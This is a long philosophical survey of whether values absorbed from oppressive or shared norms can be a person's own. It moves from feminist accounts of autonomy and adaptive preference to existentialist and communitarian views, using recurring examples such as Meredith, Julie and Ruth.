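In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), Natalie Stoljar argues that such cases defeat every procedural theory. The feminist intuition is that preferences "influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Her main evidence is Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances*, a study of women who had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions, although they had access to contraception and knew how to use it. Luker rejected the charge that these women were irrational, concluding that they had weighed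 the costs and benefits of contraception and decided to take the risk.

*Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee, 2022) lists some of the norms that Stoljar finds in Luker's interviews, including that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that sex before marriage is wrong, that bearing children makes a woman worthier, and that a woman may bargain for marriage by proving her fertility. A woman who accepts that planning for sex is unseemly has a reason not to carry contraceptives, because carrying them would show that she had planned to have sex.

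1. Luker's women could pass all the procedural tests. They endorsed their preferences, which were coherent, and they knew their own minds. Nothing inhibited their reflection, and they would not have resisted the development of these preferences if they had attended to it.
2. They acted on false and oppressive norms that they had internalized.
3. Preferences influenced by such norms are not autonomous.
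4. So passing the procedural tests is not enough for autonomy.

Stoljar supports premise 3 with the idea of normative competence. As Lee explains it, a person has this competence only if her beliefs are true and she can think critically about her decisions. A woman who thinks motherhood makes her worthier has a false belief, and Stoljar holds that internalizing the norm has left her unable to see that the belief is false. Stoljar concludes from this inability that Luker's women were not autonomous. JoJo, the dictator's son in Susan Wolf's example, has a similar inability.

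Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, rejects the common view that false beliefs make a person's decisions less autonomous. Taylor's position is plausible for many mistakes. A man who donates to a fraudulent charity acts on his own generosity, even if he is wrong about where the money goes. Stoljar can answer that Luker's women were wrong about what makes a woman worthy, which is a mistake within the value itself. But people often make such mistakes about honour, rank and nation, and we still call the resulting values theirs. Stoljar's argument therefore depends mostly on the women's supposed inability to detect the mistake.

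The history of feminism gives some reason to doubt that internalizing a norm produces this inability. Widdows describes the consciousness-raising of the 1960s and 1970s, which helped women reject the idea that only men were intelligent enough to be doctors or lawyers. If women who had absorbed this idea could recognize through discussion that it was false, then absorbing it had not destroyed their capacity to recognize this. Stoljar might reply that the discussions restored a capacity the women had lost. She would then need a way to tell a lost capacity from one that a woman had never had occasion to use.

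Elizabeth Sperry disputes premise 2. Women in the 1960s had powerful economic and social reasons to marry, and some of Luker's women may have taken risks because they knew that the men they hoped to marry wanted proof of fertility. Such a woman responds to men's standards without sharing them. In Bicchieri's terms, she follows a social norm without a moral conviction behind it. One of Luker's women stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, and Sperry interprets this decision as a protest against deformed desires. However, Lee points out that Sperry accepts that a modest number of the women may have lacked normative competence. Sperry's objection therefore shows that Stoljar's argument applies to fewer women, but does not refute it.

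### Desires that information would not change

Susan Babbitt argues that for some women the problem is more fundamental than false belief. Even if the Deferential Wife reasoned well, had complete information, and could vividly picture the consequences of each choice, Babbitt thinks she would still choose to defer, because being inferior to men is part of her social and historical identity. She would have to undergo a conversion in her sense of who she is before she could choose the independence that is in her objective interest.

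If Babbitt is right, the most thoroughly oppressed people will pass any test based on what they would endorse if they knew all the facts. That is a serious problem for Geuss's test and for Killmister's standard of fully informed endorsement. But the same argument makes it hard to deny that the wife's deference is her own, since Babbitt holds that information wouldn't change her mind because deference defines her. The conversion might make her better off, but it would do so by giving her different values rather than revealing ones she already held.

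### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana's explanation depends on the power others have over a woman, not on what she believes or values. Her example, the "Taliban Woman", embraces a subservient role that she thinks the Quran requires. She is not allowed to support herself, travel without a male relative or decide how her daughters are educated. Her husband has legal custody of the children, and she knows that any show of independence will bring harsh punishment. Oshana allows that the woman may have reflected well and may not have low self-esteem. She still denies that the woman is autonomous, because other people have the power to direct her life.

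By the same reasoning, a competent prisoner becomes autonomous when he is released, even if he would prefer to return to prison. Oshana is therefore assessing people's circumstances rather than their values. She grants that the Taliban Woman's original decision to accept her role, considered separately, may have been autonomous. Her theory gives us a reason to change the laws the woman lives under, but no reason to deny that her faith is her own.

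The example of the Taliban Woman may also be unrealistic. In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Herr cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's finding that the overwhelming majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or in subtle ways. The few who identified with the regime's ideology often gained status by enforcing it on other women. Philosophers who treat the Taliban Woman as typical risk mistaking obedience under threat for belief.

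### Enoch's version for liberals

Liberals tend to respect whatever competent adults agree to. John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should leave it alone because the women entered it voluntarily. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) objects that Mill failed to ask what had shaped the women's will. He tries to show how liberals can take consent seriously and still be suspicious of it.

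On this account, consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and autonomy includes two values, sovereignty and nonalienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the final say on it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine what happens. Friends who hide a man's cigarettes because he is committed to quitting may bring his life closer to his commitments, but they infringe his sovereignty. For Christman, by contrast, alienation depends on how a person responds to a trait when she reflects on it.

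Enoch then distinguishes cases that people tend to group together as false consciousness. A poorly paid Walmart employee votes in the belief that anyone can rise in America, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college. His political choices rest on a false belief, which may or may not come from adapting to limited options. A Mormon woman who becomes a man's third wife might simply prefer this to remaining unmarried in her community, in which case she has chosen her best available option. Enoch says that taking that option away without improving the others would add insult to injury. Her preference is adaptive if she has come to prefer a polygamous marriage even to an equal one that she cannot have.

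Enoch argues that adaptive preferences suffer from an "autonomy deficit" when injustice has helped to cause them. One of Enoch's examples is a teenager who wants to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. Suppose that another girl makes the same change because no conservatory admits women. The two girls may be psychologically alike, but only the second girl's preference has this deficit.

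This result is strange as an answer to whether philosophy is each girl's own passion, since both may love it equally. It makes more sense as a rule about consent. The conservatory cannot defend its exclusion of women by citing the second girl's preference for philosophy, because the exclusion produced that preference. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, notes that, on Enoch's view, choices with the deficit also lack the usual protection against interference. Enoch is tentative about what governments should do, partly because interfering with such a choice still infringes the person's sovereignty.

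*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) considers people who consent to arrangements because they have altruistic preferences or value almost nothing in their own lives except productivity. These preferences are genuine, and their content is not troubling in itself, since altruism can be admirable when people acquire it in another way. The post concludes that the problem must lie in how the person came to have the preference, though outside influence alone cannot be the problem. If this is correct, Stoljar's appeal to false and oppressive norms will miss some worrying cases, because a selfless wife and a selfless nurse may value exactly the same thing.

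### Whether the explanation is circular

Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, argues that philosophers should decide what purpose the concept of autonomy should serve before they choose between theories of it. One possible purpose is to identify what makes oppression wrong. A theory that defines autonomy as freedom from oppressive norms cannot do this, because its explanation would be circular. Luker's women would lack autonomy because oppressive norms shaped their wishes, and those norms would be wrong because they deprive women of autonomy. Nor will such a theory persuade someone like Christman, who can agree that a norm is oppressive but deny that accepting it makes a woman less autonomous.

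Stoljar can avoid the circularity by describing oppression in other terms. Marilyn Frye, for example, defines it as a set of social structures that disadvantage some groups to benefit others. Stoljar also explains how the damage happens by claiming that internalized norms prevent women from seeing that those norms are false. But this explanation does not require oppression. A man who could not see that a harmless superstition about eclipses was false would have the same incapacity as Luker's women, although nobody oppressed him.

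### People who benefit from the norm

Privileged people absorb oppressive norms too. Lee illustrates this with a character from Meyers's work, the "unregenerate macho male", who thinks a man should overpower his wife. He may beat her to remind her of her place, and he respects himself for it. His society taught him this norm, and he can't see that his conduct is cruel, so he lacks normative competence. Stoljar would then have to say he is as non-autonomous as the women in Luker's study.

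Lee finds this implausible and argues that autonomy depends partly on social standing. The husband's advantages shape what he can do and how others treat his decisions, so he is more autonomous than a woman disadvantaged by the norm. Like Oshana's theory, Lee's answer concerns power over one's life and doesn't settle which values are one's own.

The husband and wife seem to be in the same position regarding whether their values are their own. If her belief in her inferiority is not hers because she absorbed it from a false norm and cannot see through it, then his belief in his superiority is not his either. Yet most people would say that his contempt for women is his own. If they are right, a value can be a person's own even when it comes from a false norm that the person cannot see through, so the wife's deference may be hers too. A critic could say that neither value is authentic, but would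 then have to discount the convictions of many confident and powerful people.

### How common internalized oppression is

Dular and Ward object to an argument they find throughout the literature, that because some oppressed people have internalized their oppression, oppressed people in general lack autonomy or good judgement. They accept that some have internalized it but point out that nobody who makes the argument gives evidence of how common this is. They also think dominant groups are much more likely to accept oppressive norms. They write that some women may believe their value lies only in their appearance, but many more men believe this about women.

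Behaviour is poor evidence of what people have internalized. A mother may leave her job because childcare is expensive and her husband earns more, without thinking that women belong at home. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recommends asking why oppressed people act as if a norm were true, instead of assuming that they believe it. The UNICEF study that Bicchieri cites supports this caution, since many caregivers who hit their children thought it was wrong.

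Dular and Ward add that the inference itself does harm, because it encourages oppressed people to distrust their own judgement. This should trouble philosophers like Govier and McLeod, who regard self-trust as a condition of autonomy. However, the objection applies to generalizations, so we can still conclude that a particular woman has internalized a degrading norm if she tells us she believes it and we have reason to take her at her word.

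### Beauty without deception

Widdows denies that false consciousness explains why women follow beauty ideals. She argues that this explanation works only if women are wrong in thinking that they benefit from beauty practices and if these practices mark women as inferior to men. She rejects both claims, although she considers today's beauty ideals very harmful.

Widdows disputes the first claim, citing research that found an earnings gap between good-looking and bad-looking people of 17 per cent for men and 12 per cent for women. Some beauty practices are also pleasant, as when friends do each other's make-up or a mother braids her daughter's hair. Consciousness-raising convinced women that they were fit to vote and to practise medicine, but did not persuade most of them to give up cosmetics. Many have heard the feminist explanation of why they wear make-up and still enjoy wearing it, so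 they seem to pass Geuss's test.

These points show that women who expect some reward for their looks are not deluded. They don't vindicate Benson's student, whose trouble comes from believing that her worth as a person depends on her appearance. A salary survey cannot support that belief, because it measures only what employers reward.

Against the second claim, Widdows argues that men now worry about their bodies and work on them too. British plastic surgeons, for example, reported a 20 per cent rise in liposuction for men in 2016. She concludes that practices common to both sexes cannot result from a patriarchal norm. This conclusion is hasty, since men might build muscle to look powerful while women diet to look delicate. Widdows concedes that this reply has some truth but thinks it needs more argument and evidence.

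### Who may overrule an endorsed value

Even if a norm is false and oppressive, it does not follow that anyone may stop a woman from living by it. Uma Narayan discusses the Pirzadi, a Sufi community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but also that veiling shows modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Khader (2020) explains in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that some of the women also depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly because of the women's visible purity.

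Narayan sees such women as bargaining with patriarchy, accepting some restrictions in return for things they want, and objects to treating them as its dupes or helpless prisoners. A single verdict on veiling would therefore be misleading. A Pirzadi woman might value modesty for its own sake, wear the veil outside the shrine for the income, and resent having had to leave school.

Narayan proposes treating a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is literally coercing her. This is a sensible rule for limiting state interference, because officials can apply it without investigating a woman's childhood or judging her religion. But it is a poor test of whether a value is authentic, because someone raised in a cult could pass it as soon as she turned eighteen.

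Herr thinks the emphasis on autonomy is a mistake in some cultures. Her example is the women's mosque movement in Egypt, which the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied in *Politics of Piety*. Women from many social backgrounds meet to study Islamic texts and to train themselves in modesty, patient endurance and the fear of God. They have gained a public role as teachers, though they teach only other women.

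Herr argues that neither Oshana nor Westlund adequately accounts for these women's agency. Oshana would deny that they are autonomous because they submit to a tradition that subordinates women to men. Herr concludes that Westlund would have to class them with deeply deferential wives, even though Mahmood recorded students aged fifteen to twenty-two arguing hotly with their teacher about how far unrelated men and women may mix. Everyone in that argument assumed that God had ordained female modesty, and the women also hope to make obedience to God so habitual that they no longer have to think about it. Herr proposes judging their agency instead by their moral capacity, the ability to distinguish right from wrong and higher from lower aims.

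The comparison with a deferential wife is questionable, because some of the women complained about their husbands' disobedience to God, so they had a standard for judging them. Herr's other comparison is more helpful. Following Mahmood, she likens the women to a pianist who submits to years of painful practice to play with mastery. Like the pianist, they know what they are training themselves to become and why they want it, which is good reason to think their piety is their own. Their moral capacity doesn't show this, because a man who learned all his ideas of right and wrong from a cult leader might have moral capacity too. Moral capacity can show that people deserve respect as moral agents, but not which values are theirs.

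Khader argues against "socially constitutive" theories, which make good social conditions part of autonomy. Examples are Oshana's theory and Stoljar's later view that an autonomous person must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss. People usually object to paternalism because it violates autonomy. But if living free of oppression is part of autonomy, then oppressed people have less autonomy by definition, and therefore a weaker claim to run their own lives than the people who dominate them. Coercing them could even count as making them more autonomous if it gave them new options.

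Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, watches her weight and takes care to seem agreeable because her colleagues would otherwise think her hostile or less competent. She has come to enjoy these practices. Ending them might benefit women in general, but Lydia would lose something she cares about. A theory that measures her gain in autonomy only by her new options would leave out this loss.

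Oshana and Stoljar defend these theories. Oshana says that social conditions diminish people's autonomy and that a concept describing this does them no harm. She also accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified. Stoljar answers that her theory calls for giving women opportunities, not forcing women to use them. Khader responds that coercion is sometimes the best way to secure an opportunity. Clare Chambers, for instance, has argued for banning breast implants so that nobody can expect women to have them.

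Catriona Mackenzie responds by dividing autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination concerns a person's opportunities, self-governance concerns her skills and capacities, and self-authorization concerns her sense that she is entitled to decide for herself. An oppressed woman may lack opportunities and still govern herself well, so reformers can improve her options without overriding her judgement. Khader replies that Mackenzie must then explain why self-governance should take priority when the dimensions conflict.

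Other critics object that it is disrespectful to say that oppressed women lack autonomy. Marilyn Friedman thinks that if a content-neutral and a substantive theory are otherwise about equally convincing, we should choose the content-neutral one because it encourages respect for more people. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, answers that this objection requires us to know whom it is disrespectful to call non-autonomous before we know what autonomy is. We don't reject a moral theory as disrespectful because it implies that many people act wrongly.

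Daventry's reply does not fully answer Khader's argument, which concerns the consequences of adopting a concept under unjust conditions. But Khader also gives reasons for avoiding paternalism that do not require the oppressed person to be autonomous. Outsiders often misjudge what she would lose from a reform. Overruling her can strengthen the prejudice that people like her can't make decisions, and ignoring her objections deprives reformers of information they need. These reasons would count against overruling Lydia even if her love of straight hair were not authentically hers. We can therefore ask whether an oppressive norm has become someone's own value without assuming that, if it hasn't, we may take the decision away from her.

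### Meredith's reasons and Julie's

For Stoljar, whether Meredith is autonomous depends on the belief behind her wish for surgery. If she wants larger breasts because she thinks a woman's worth lies in pleasing men, and she cannot see that this is false, she is not autonomous, however long she has reflected. If instead she thinks her partner's tastes are shallow but wants to keep him because she can't afford the rent alone, she is bargaining, as Sperry thinks some of the women Luker studied were, and the norm is not one of her values.

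Oshana would ask whether Meredith has the money and the legal freedom to leave. Enoch would ask what alternative she is comparing the operation with. If the only alternative is losing her partner, surgery may be the better of two poor options. If she has persuaded herself that she would choose surgery even over being loved as she is, her preference may be adaptive, and her consent would carry less weight if injustice had helped produce that preference. A ban like the one Chambers proposes would prevent the operation in all these cases. Khader objects that restrictions on beauty practices can reinforce the idea that women need others to decide for them.

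Stoljar's theory can explain why people worry about Meredith more than Julie, even though both absorbed their norms early. Julie's parents taught her that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, which is true. But Stoljar also requires the ability to reflect critically, and Killmister supposes that Julie could not give up this conviction if she tried. If that means she could not recognize a good argument against it, Julie would lack normative competence too, even though she is right.

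## Existentialist accounts of conformity

Julie may be right about what a woman is worth and Meredith wrong, but both may treat the question as settled by their upbringing. Existentialist philosophers would criticize both women for this. They care less about where a value came from than about how a person holds it, and above all whether she treats it as hers to keep or give up. The tradition runs from Søren Kierkegaard and Friedrich Nietzsche in the nineteenth century to Martin Heidegger, Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir in the twentieth. These philosophers can grant that a person got all her first values from other people, but they deny that this settles who she is, because she still has to decide what to do with those values.

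### The crowd and the herd

Kierkegaard, a Christian, wrote that "the crowd is untruth", and by "the crowd" he meant roughly public opinion, including whatever an age takes for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existentialism* (2004), he thought the crowd relieves people of the burden of being themselves, since nobody needs to become a Christian if everyone already is one.

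In the Bible, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son. Abraham has no objective reason to think that the command comes from God. Kierkegaard judges Abraham by how passionately he makes this uncertain command his own, regardless of what it tells him to do. By this standard, Naomi's Calvinism could become her own without any change of doctrine. She would have to stop relying on her family's belief and take on the risk of believing it herself.

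Nietzsche was suspicious of conscience too. He argued that Judeo-Christian morality began as the resentment of the weak against the strong, and that people later internalized it. Someone proud of obeying her own moral law may therefore be a herd animal that has trained itself to be docile. Nietzsche proposed instead giving one's life a style, as an artist gives unity to a work without following a general rule. He thought only a few strong people could do this, so most adults would fail a test of authenticity based on it.

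### What one does

Heidegger gave the fullest account of conformity in *Being and Time* (1927). His term *das Man* comes from the German pronoun for "one", as in "one doesn't stare at strangers". Translators render it as "the One", "the anyone" or "the They".

In everyday life, people act according to what "one does." A woman out walking keeps to the edge of a field without deliberating, because the field belongs to somebody. These shared norms also let people make sense of situations and actions. A teacher has to draw on accepted ways of running a lesson, or nobody, including herself, could recognize her actions as teaching. But the same norms also mark out the appropriate response to a situation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* explains that they therefore relieve her of the responsibility of choosing. If a pupil asks why she gives marks, she can answer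 that one does, and no particular person made that decision.

This kind of conformity extends to feelings. Heidegger wrote that we find shocking what "they" find shocking. Nobody needs to enforce it, and the people involved may never have thought of it as a rule.

### A condition of all action or a failing

Heidegger described the One both as a basic part of being human and as something in which people lose themselves, and his readers disagree about which description is fundamental. In a review of the collection *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity*, Moran (2018) contrasts Frederick Olafson, who sees the One as a deformation of social life, with Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks it supplies the norms that make any action possible. Moran sides with Dreyfus, because a person must already live in some style before she can adapt it.

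But Stephen Mulhall points out that if everyone necessarily falls in with the One, authenticity looks impossible. Dreyfus answers by distinguishing falling, the absorption in ordinary activities that happens to everyone, from fleeing, a motivated attempt to identify oneself with one's assigned roles. Taylor Carman finds this incomplete because it explains why people start out conforming but not why they are continually drawn back to conformity. Carman and Stephan Käufer suggest that the pull comes from having to coordinate with others. For instance, a father who must keep explaining his choices to other parents may gradually come to think about them only in terms those parents accept.

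Thonhauser (2020), in *Authenticity and Critique*, distinguishes the One from the "One-self". The One provides the ways of living available in a society, while the One-self is a way of taking them up in which a person no longer sees that they could be different. Thonhauser contrasts authenticity only with the One-self, not with the One.

This distinction seems to mediate successfully between Olafson and Dreyfus. A speaker can't do without her language, but she can do without its clichés.

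Koo (2017), in *Heidegger's Underdeveloped Conception of the Undistinguishedness (Indifferenz) of Everyday Human Existence*, distinguishes two groups of people who conform. Those Koo calls undistinguished have never noticed that they have a choice about how to live, while those Koo calls disowned have noticed and fled back to what everyone does. Moran thinks Heidegger's text gives this division little support, though Koo cites three passages in which Heidegger mentions a third possibility besides owning one's existence and failing to own it. Whatever Heidegger intended, the difference matters for absorbed norms, because it is much harder to criticize someone for avoiding a choice she has never seen.

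### Taking over a norm without escaping it

Heidegger's word for "authenticity", *Eigentlichkeit*, contains the German word for "own". He thought people come to own their lives through anxiety, a mood in which the familiar world stops mattering and no role or rule seems to settle how to live. Someone in this state can choose to take charge of her life or go back to doing what people ordinarily do.

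In Koo's translation, Heidegger calls owning oneself a "modification of the anyone" and says that nobody can ever escape the everyday interpretation of the world in which she grew up. Even a new idea takes shape from that interpretation and against it. A person who owns herself therefore doesn't discover a private stock of values. If Clara decides to have a child, nearly everything she knows about being a mother will come from her culture. She can still take up one of that culture's ways of being a mother as her own decision and drop the parts she can't defend. Hana, who wants to leave home to become her own person, would not need to find values free of her parents' influence.

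Scholars disagree about what owning a life involves. Dreyfus treats it as a skill in responding to particular situations, with social norms as a rough guide. Denis McManus thinks the authentic person makes herself answerable by judging what to do in light of all the demands her situation places on her. Golob (2024) proposes in *What does authenticity do in Being and Time* that authenticity is an awareness, perhaps only a dim one, of certain structural facts about norms. Thonhauser similarly identifies it with seeing that no norm has an ultimate foundation, and adds that this awareness can't become a settled way of life.

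McManus's reading is the most useful for deciding whether a value is one's own, because a woman can judge a particular norm in this way and live by her judgement for years. The awareness Thonhauser describes applies equally to every norm, so it cannot show that Ruth's observance of the Sabbath is her own but her shame about her body is not.

### Sartre's waiter

Sartre's best-known example of conformity is a café waiter. *Beyond adaptive preferences* (Knowles, 2021) describes him as someone who immerses himself in a social role and so conceals his freedom from himself. Suppose a customer insults one of his colleagues, and the waiter looks away because waiters don't answer back. He is a waiter, and his employer may dismiss him if he speaks up. Sartre calls such facts a person's facticity. But the waiter could speak up and accept the consequences, or look for other work. Sartre calls this ability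 to go beyond the given facts transcendence. The waiter is in bad faith, a kind of self-deception, because he treats his job as if it were as fixed as his height.

The waiter could also be in bad faith by exaggerating his freedom. He might tell himself that ten years of waiting on tables have nothing to do with who he is, or that his lack of money doesn't limit what he can do next.

A person can be wholeheartedly committed to a norm and still hold it in bad faith. Sartre imagines a man who decides to believe that his friend likes him and tries to treat this as a settled fact. But if he sustains the belief by choice, he could also give it up, and he deceives himself if he refuses to admit this. Ruth, who passes Frankfurt's test of wholeheartedness, could make the same mistake about the Sabbath. She would be in bad faith if she told herself that keeping the Sabbath is simply what she is, and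 that she therefore has nothing to decide.

Frankfurt would object that people can't help loving some things. Sartre can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying, "I could have acted otherwise. Agreed. But at what price?" For Ruth, giving up the Sabbath might change everything else she cares about. She can say so without pretending that she has no choice.

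Sartre's argument may apply too broadly, because if every firm conviction involves self-deception, the charge of bad faith no longer distinguishes Ruth from anyone else. He mentions a "self-recovery" from bad faith, which he calls authenticity, but doesn't describe it in that book. Linda Bell suggests that a person might achieve it by acknowledging that she genuinely holds a belief, that it is central to her life, and that she could still give it up.

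Religious belief raises another difficulty. Sartre rejects the assumption that values exist independently of human beings, which he considers part of the "spirit of seriousness". Naomi makes this assumption about God's law. If that alone put her in bad faith, she would fail Sartre's test merely for disagreeing with him about metaphysics. A fairer test would be whether she admits, as Kierkegaard's Abraham does, that nobody else can decide for her whether to trust God and obey.

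### Beauvoir on comfort and confinement

Beauvoir explains why people might prefer bad faith. In *The Second Sex* (1949), she describes women who make themselves passive and dependent partly to avoid "the anguish and stress of an authentically assumed existence". For example, a wife who lets her husband decide what is decent and whom to vote for never has to find out that her own judgement was wrong.

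Beauvoir thinks comfort explains only part of conformity. According to *Existentialism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that replaced the 2004 article, she argues that women tend to internalize a male view of the world in which they are weak and inferior. Taboos, laws and economic arrangements also close off other ways to live. She found similar confinement among old people and among Black Americans under segregation. Sartre at first described freedom as absolute but came to agree that a person's situation limits it. He later described people as thoroughly conditioned by society but able to give back something other than exactly what that conditioning gave them.

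### Knowles's alternative to adaptive preferences

Knowles uses these ideas to explain why some women support norms that subordinate them. The usual explanation is that these women have adapted their preferences to oppression. Knowles finds that this explanation assumes both that oppressive circumstances impose the preference and that, without them, the woman would naturally move towards a freer and more flourishing life.

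The main counterexample comes from the journalist Ariel Levy, who in 2005 described the "female chauvinist pig", a woman who joins in treating women as sexual objects and mocks those who complain. Many of the women Levy had in mind were rich and highly educated, so deprivation doesn't explain their behaviour. Some had other good careers open to them, so they were not giving up dignity for an income, unlike Khader's underfed mother, who gives up food for security. They also didn't seem to lack self-respect. Internalized oppression might still explain their behaviour, but Knowles thinks this explanation risks ignoring what the women say about their own enjoyment.

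Knowles therefore distinguishes two kinds of self-subordination. It is local when oppressive circumstances lead someone to accept a limited role, as with the underfed mother. It is global when someone treats her roles as binding and refuses to question them, whatever their content. George Bowling, the dissatisfied suburban husband in George Orwell's *Coming Up for Air*, subordinates himself globally, although he is not oppressed. Levy's women show both kinds, because they live in a sexist culture and treat its scripts as binding.

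The explanation for the global kind is that a person finds it hard to bear that nothing outside her can finally tell her who to be. Knowles cites Andrea Dworkin's account, in which right-wing women oppose expanding women's rights partly because fixed rules protect them from their fear of the unknown.

Knowles needs only the plausible claim that people do not always seek freedom when nothing prevents them. It is harder to show that global self-subordination has no external cause. Meyers attributes women's attachment to self-subordinating roles to socialization, and parents like those in Mele's example can teach a child to dread questions. Levy's women grew up with the same beauty norms as Benson's student, and their wealth as adults does not undo that. Checking whether a woman still holds to a norm after others stop expecting her to follow it could rule out present pressure, but not the possibility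 that her upbringing taught her to fear uncertainty.

### One value held in two ways

On any of these accounts, two people can hold the same value differently. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Miriam also keeps the Sabbath. Both light candles on Friday and leave their phones in a drawer. Ruth knows that she could stop and takes responsibility for continuing, even when it disappoints her friends. Miriam has never thought of it as something she does, because everyone she knows does it. Only Ruth owns the practice in the existentialist sense.

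Rebellion does not prove authenticity either. Moran reports that Hans Bernhard Schmid holds that authenticity is not a matter of embracing or rejecting a social role, and that Dieter Thomä warns that a person can lose herself by becoming a type. A teenager who leaves the synagogue and adopts the clothes, music and opinions of a Goth may only be copying a different group.

But it doesn't follow that the Sabbath is alien to Miriam. She may love it, and it might well pass Christman's test. Heidegger said that an unowned understanding of oneself can be genuine. Existentialist authenticity is therefore better understood as a further achievement than as the minimum a value must meet to be someone's own. As a minimum, it would demand too much, as Valdman's requirement of deliberation does.

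### Choosing without a standard

In Sartre's famous example, a young man must either join the Resistance or stay with his sick mother, and no rule can make the choice for him. Aho (2023), in *Notes to Existentialism*, calls the resulting objection the problem of "decisionism", meaning that authenticity provides no guidance on what people should do. Abraham could pass Kierkegaard's test while preparing to kill his son. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and scholars still dispute how his philosophy bears on that decision.

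Beauvoir tries to set a limit by arguing that anyone who wills her own freedom must also will the freedom of others, so an authentic life can't include oppressing them. This may be a good moral principle, but it would be an odd test of whether a person's values are her own. If a bully knows he could stop and takes full responsibility for continuing, his cruelty seems to be his own.

The lack of moral guidance is therefore not a serious problem for an account of ownership, but the lack of any standard at all would be. If nothing the young man already cared about counted for either option, his choice would be no more his than the result of a coin toss. Charles Taylor objects to radical choice on similar grounds, arguing that a person can't simply decide what is important. The young man faces a dilemma only because he already loves his mother and hates the occupation. Taylor's objection applies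 less to Heidegger's view than to Sartre's early one, because someone who modifies shared norms still has other norms to judge by.

### Responsibility and blame

Describing oppressed people as complicit, or as fleeing from freedom, can sound like blaming them. Knowles answers that complicity is an ordinary human tendency, not a defect specific to women, and that the aim is to explain it. Recognizing the same tendency in ourselves may make us more sympathetic to a woman who excuses a violent husband. Knowles also accepts that global self-subordination may matter less in such extreme cases.

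This reply only partly succeeds, since "refusing responsibility" is normally a criticism. Koo's distinction helps limit who can be criticized this way. A girl who has never encountered another way to live has not avoided a choice, and neither had Vasanti while she saw no way out of her violent marriage. Before accusing someone of bad faith, we should find out what she knew and what would have happened to her if she had refused. The accusation fits a wealthy woman who says she has no choice about a party she could easily skip, but not a woman who says the same about a marriage she can't safely leave.

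### Signs that someone holds a norm in the right way

Heidegger thought that a resolute person commits herself to a way of life while remaining free to take the commitment back, though she need not keep changing her mind. If Ruth keeps the Sabbath this way, she should be able to describe circumstances in which she would reconsider it, and she should treat hard cases as hers to decide. Suppose a grieving friend rings on a Saturday and Ruth doesn't answer. It would be a good sign if she later said that she had decided not to answer and was sorry for the hurt this caused. It would be a worse sign if she said only that it was not up to her.

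The philosopher Michael Rings argues that a person's commitments are authentic only if she acknowledges the facts of her history and present circumstances. Ruth would not meet this condition if she insisted that her parents had nothing to do with her faith. Her reaction to people who live differently is weaker evidence of whether her faith is authentic. If she feels contempt for them, she may be unable to bear seeing the norm as optional, or she may have considered the alternatives and found them bad.

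People's descriptions of their choices can make their values seem more or less authentic than they are. Someone who has read Sartre may say that she chooses everything she does, but only because her friends talk that way. A farmer may know that he could sell the farm, and stay, without ever using the word "freedom". How they act when following the norm requires a sacrifice, and whether they accept responsibility for that sacrifice, is better evidence than their vocabulary.

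If Meredith says that any woman would have the surgery for a man she loved, she is treating a norm as though it had made the decision for her. She may instead say that she could refuse, that he may leave her anyway, and that she will have chosen the scars herself. Her wish is the same in both cases, but it is authentic in the existentialist sense only in the second. Julie may say that she had to leave because of how her parents raised her. But even if she can't give up what they taught her, she still had to decide whether to leave that morning, argue with her partner or give him another chance, and she can take responsibility for that decision.

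## Communitarian views: shared norms as part of the self

Telling Julie to take responsibility for what she does with her parents' lesson assumes that she is separate from the lesson. Communitarian philosophers doubt that people can always separate themselves from what they have absorbed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, the modern debate began as a reaction to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that people have a supreme interest in shaping and revising their own plans of life. The best-known critics were Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor, Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Walzer. They didn't choose the name "communitarian". According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Communitarianism*, MacIntyre denies ever having been one, Sandel prefers the label "republican", and Taylor calls himself a liberal.

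### The strong claim and the weak one

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim that communities cause people to have many of their values. If Naomi had grown up in Kyoto, she would probably not be a Calvinist. The weak claim allows that Naomi exists apart from her Calvinism, so we can still ask whether her upbringing distorted her. The strong claim, that shared norms are part of the self, is meant to rule that question out.

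1. Some norms that a person shares with her community are part of what her self is. They are not influences on a self that exists apart from them.
2. A norm can distort a self only if the self has a shape of its own apart from that norm.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether these norms distort her.

The comparison with language makes this easier to accept. Naomi learned English from her parents, but nobody thinks English distorted thoughts she would otherwise have had without language. If some norms are like this, the socialization argument relies on a mistaken inference, because what other people instil in a person doesn't always come from outside her. The strong claim also differs from Oshana's view that social conditions are part of autonomy, because it concerns what a self is, whether or not that self is autonomous.

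The second premise is doubtful, however, because one part of a thing can distort another. A tight scar is part of a hand, yet it keeps the fingers from closing. Similarly, Ruth's shame about her body could be part of who she is but still stop her from enjoying things she loves.

### Sandel against the unencumbered self

Sandel argues that Rawls relies on an "unencumbered self", which exists before it has any particular aims. Such a self is always distinct from its values. If Naomi were such a self, she could give up her faith much as she might take off a coat, and remain the same person. No commitment could matter so much that giving it up would "call into question the person I am" (quoted in the Mises Review).

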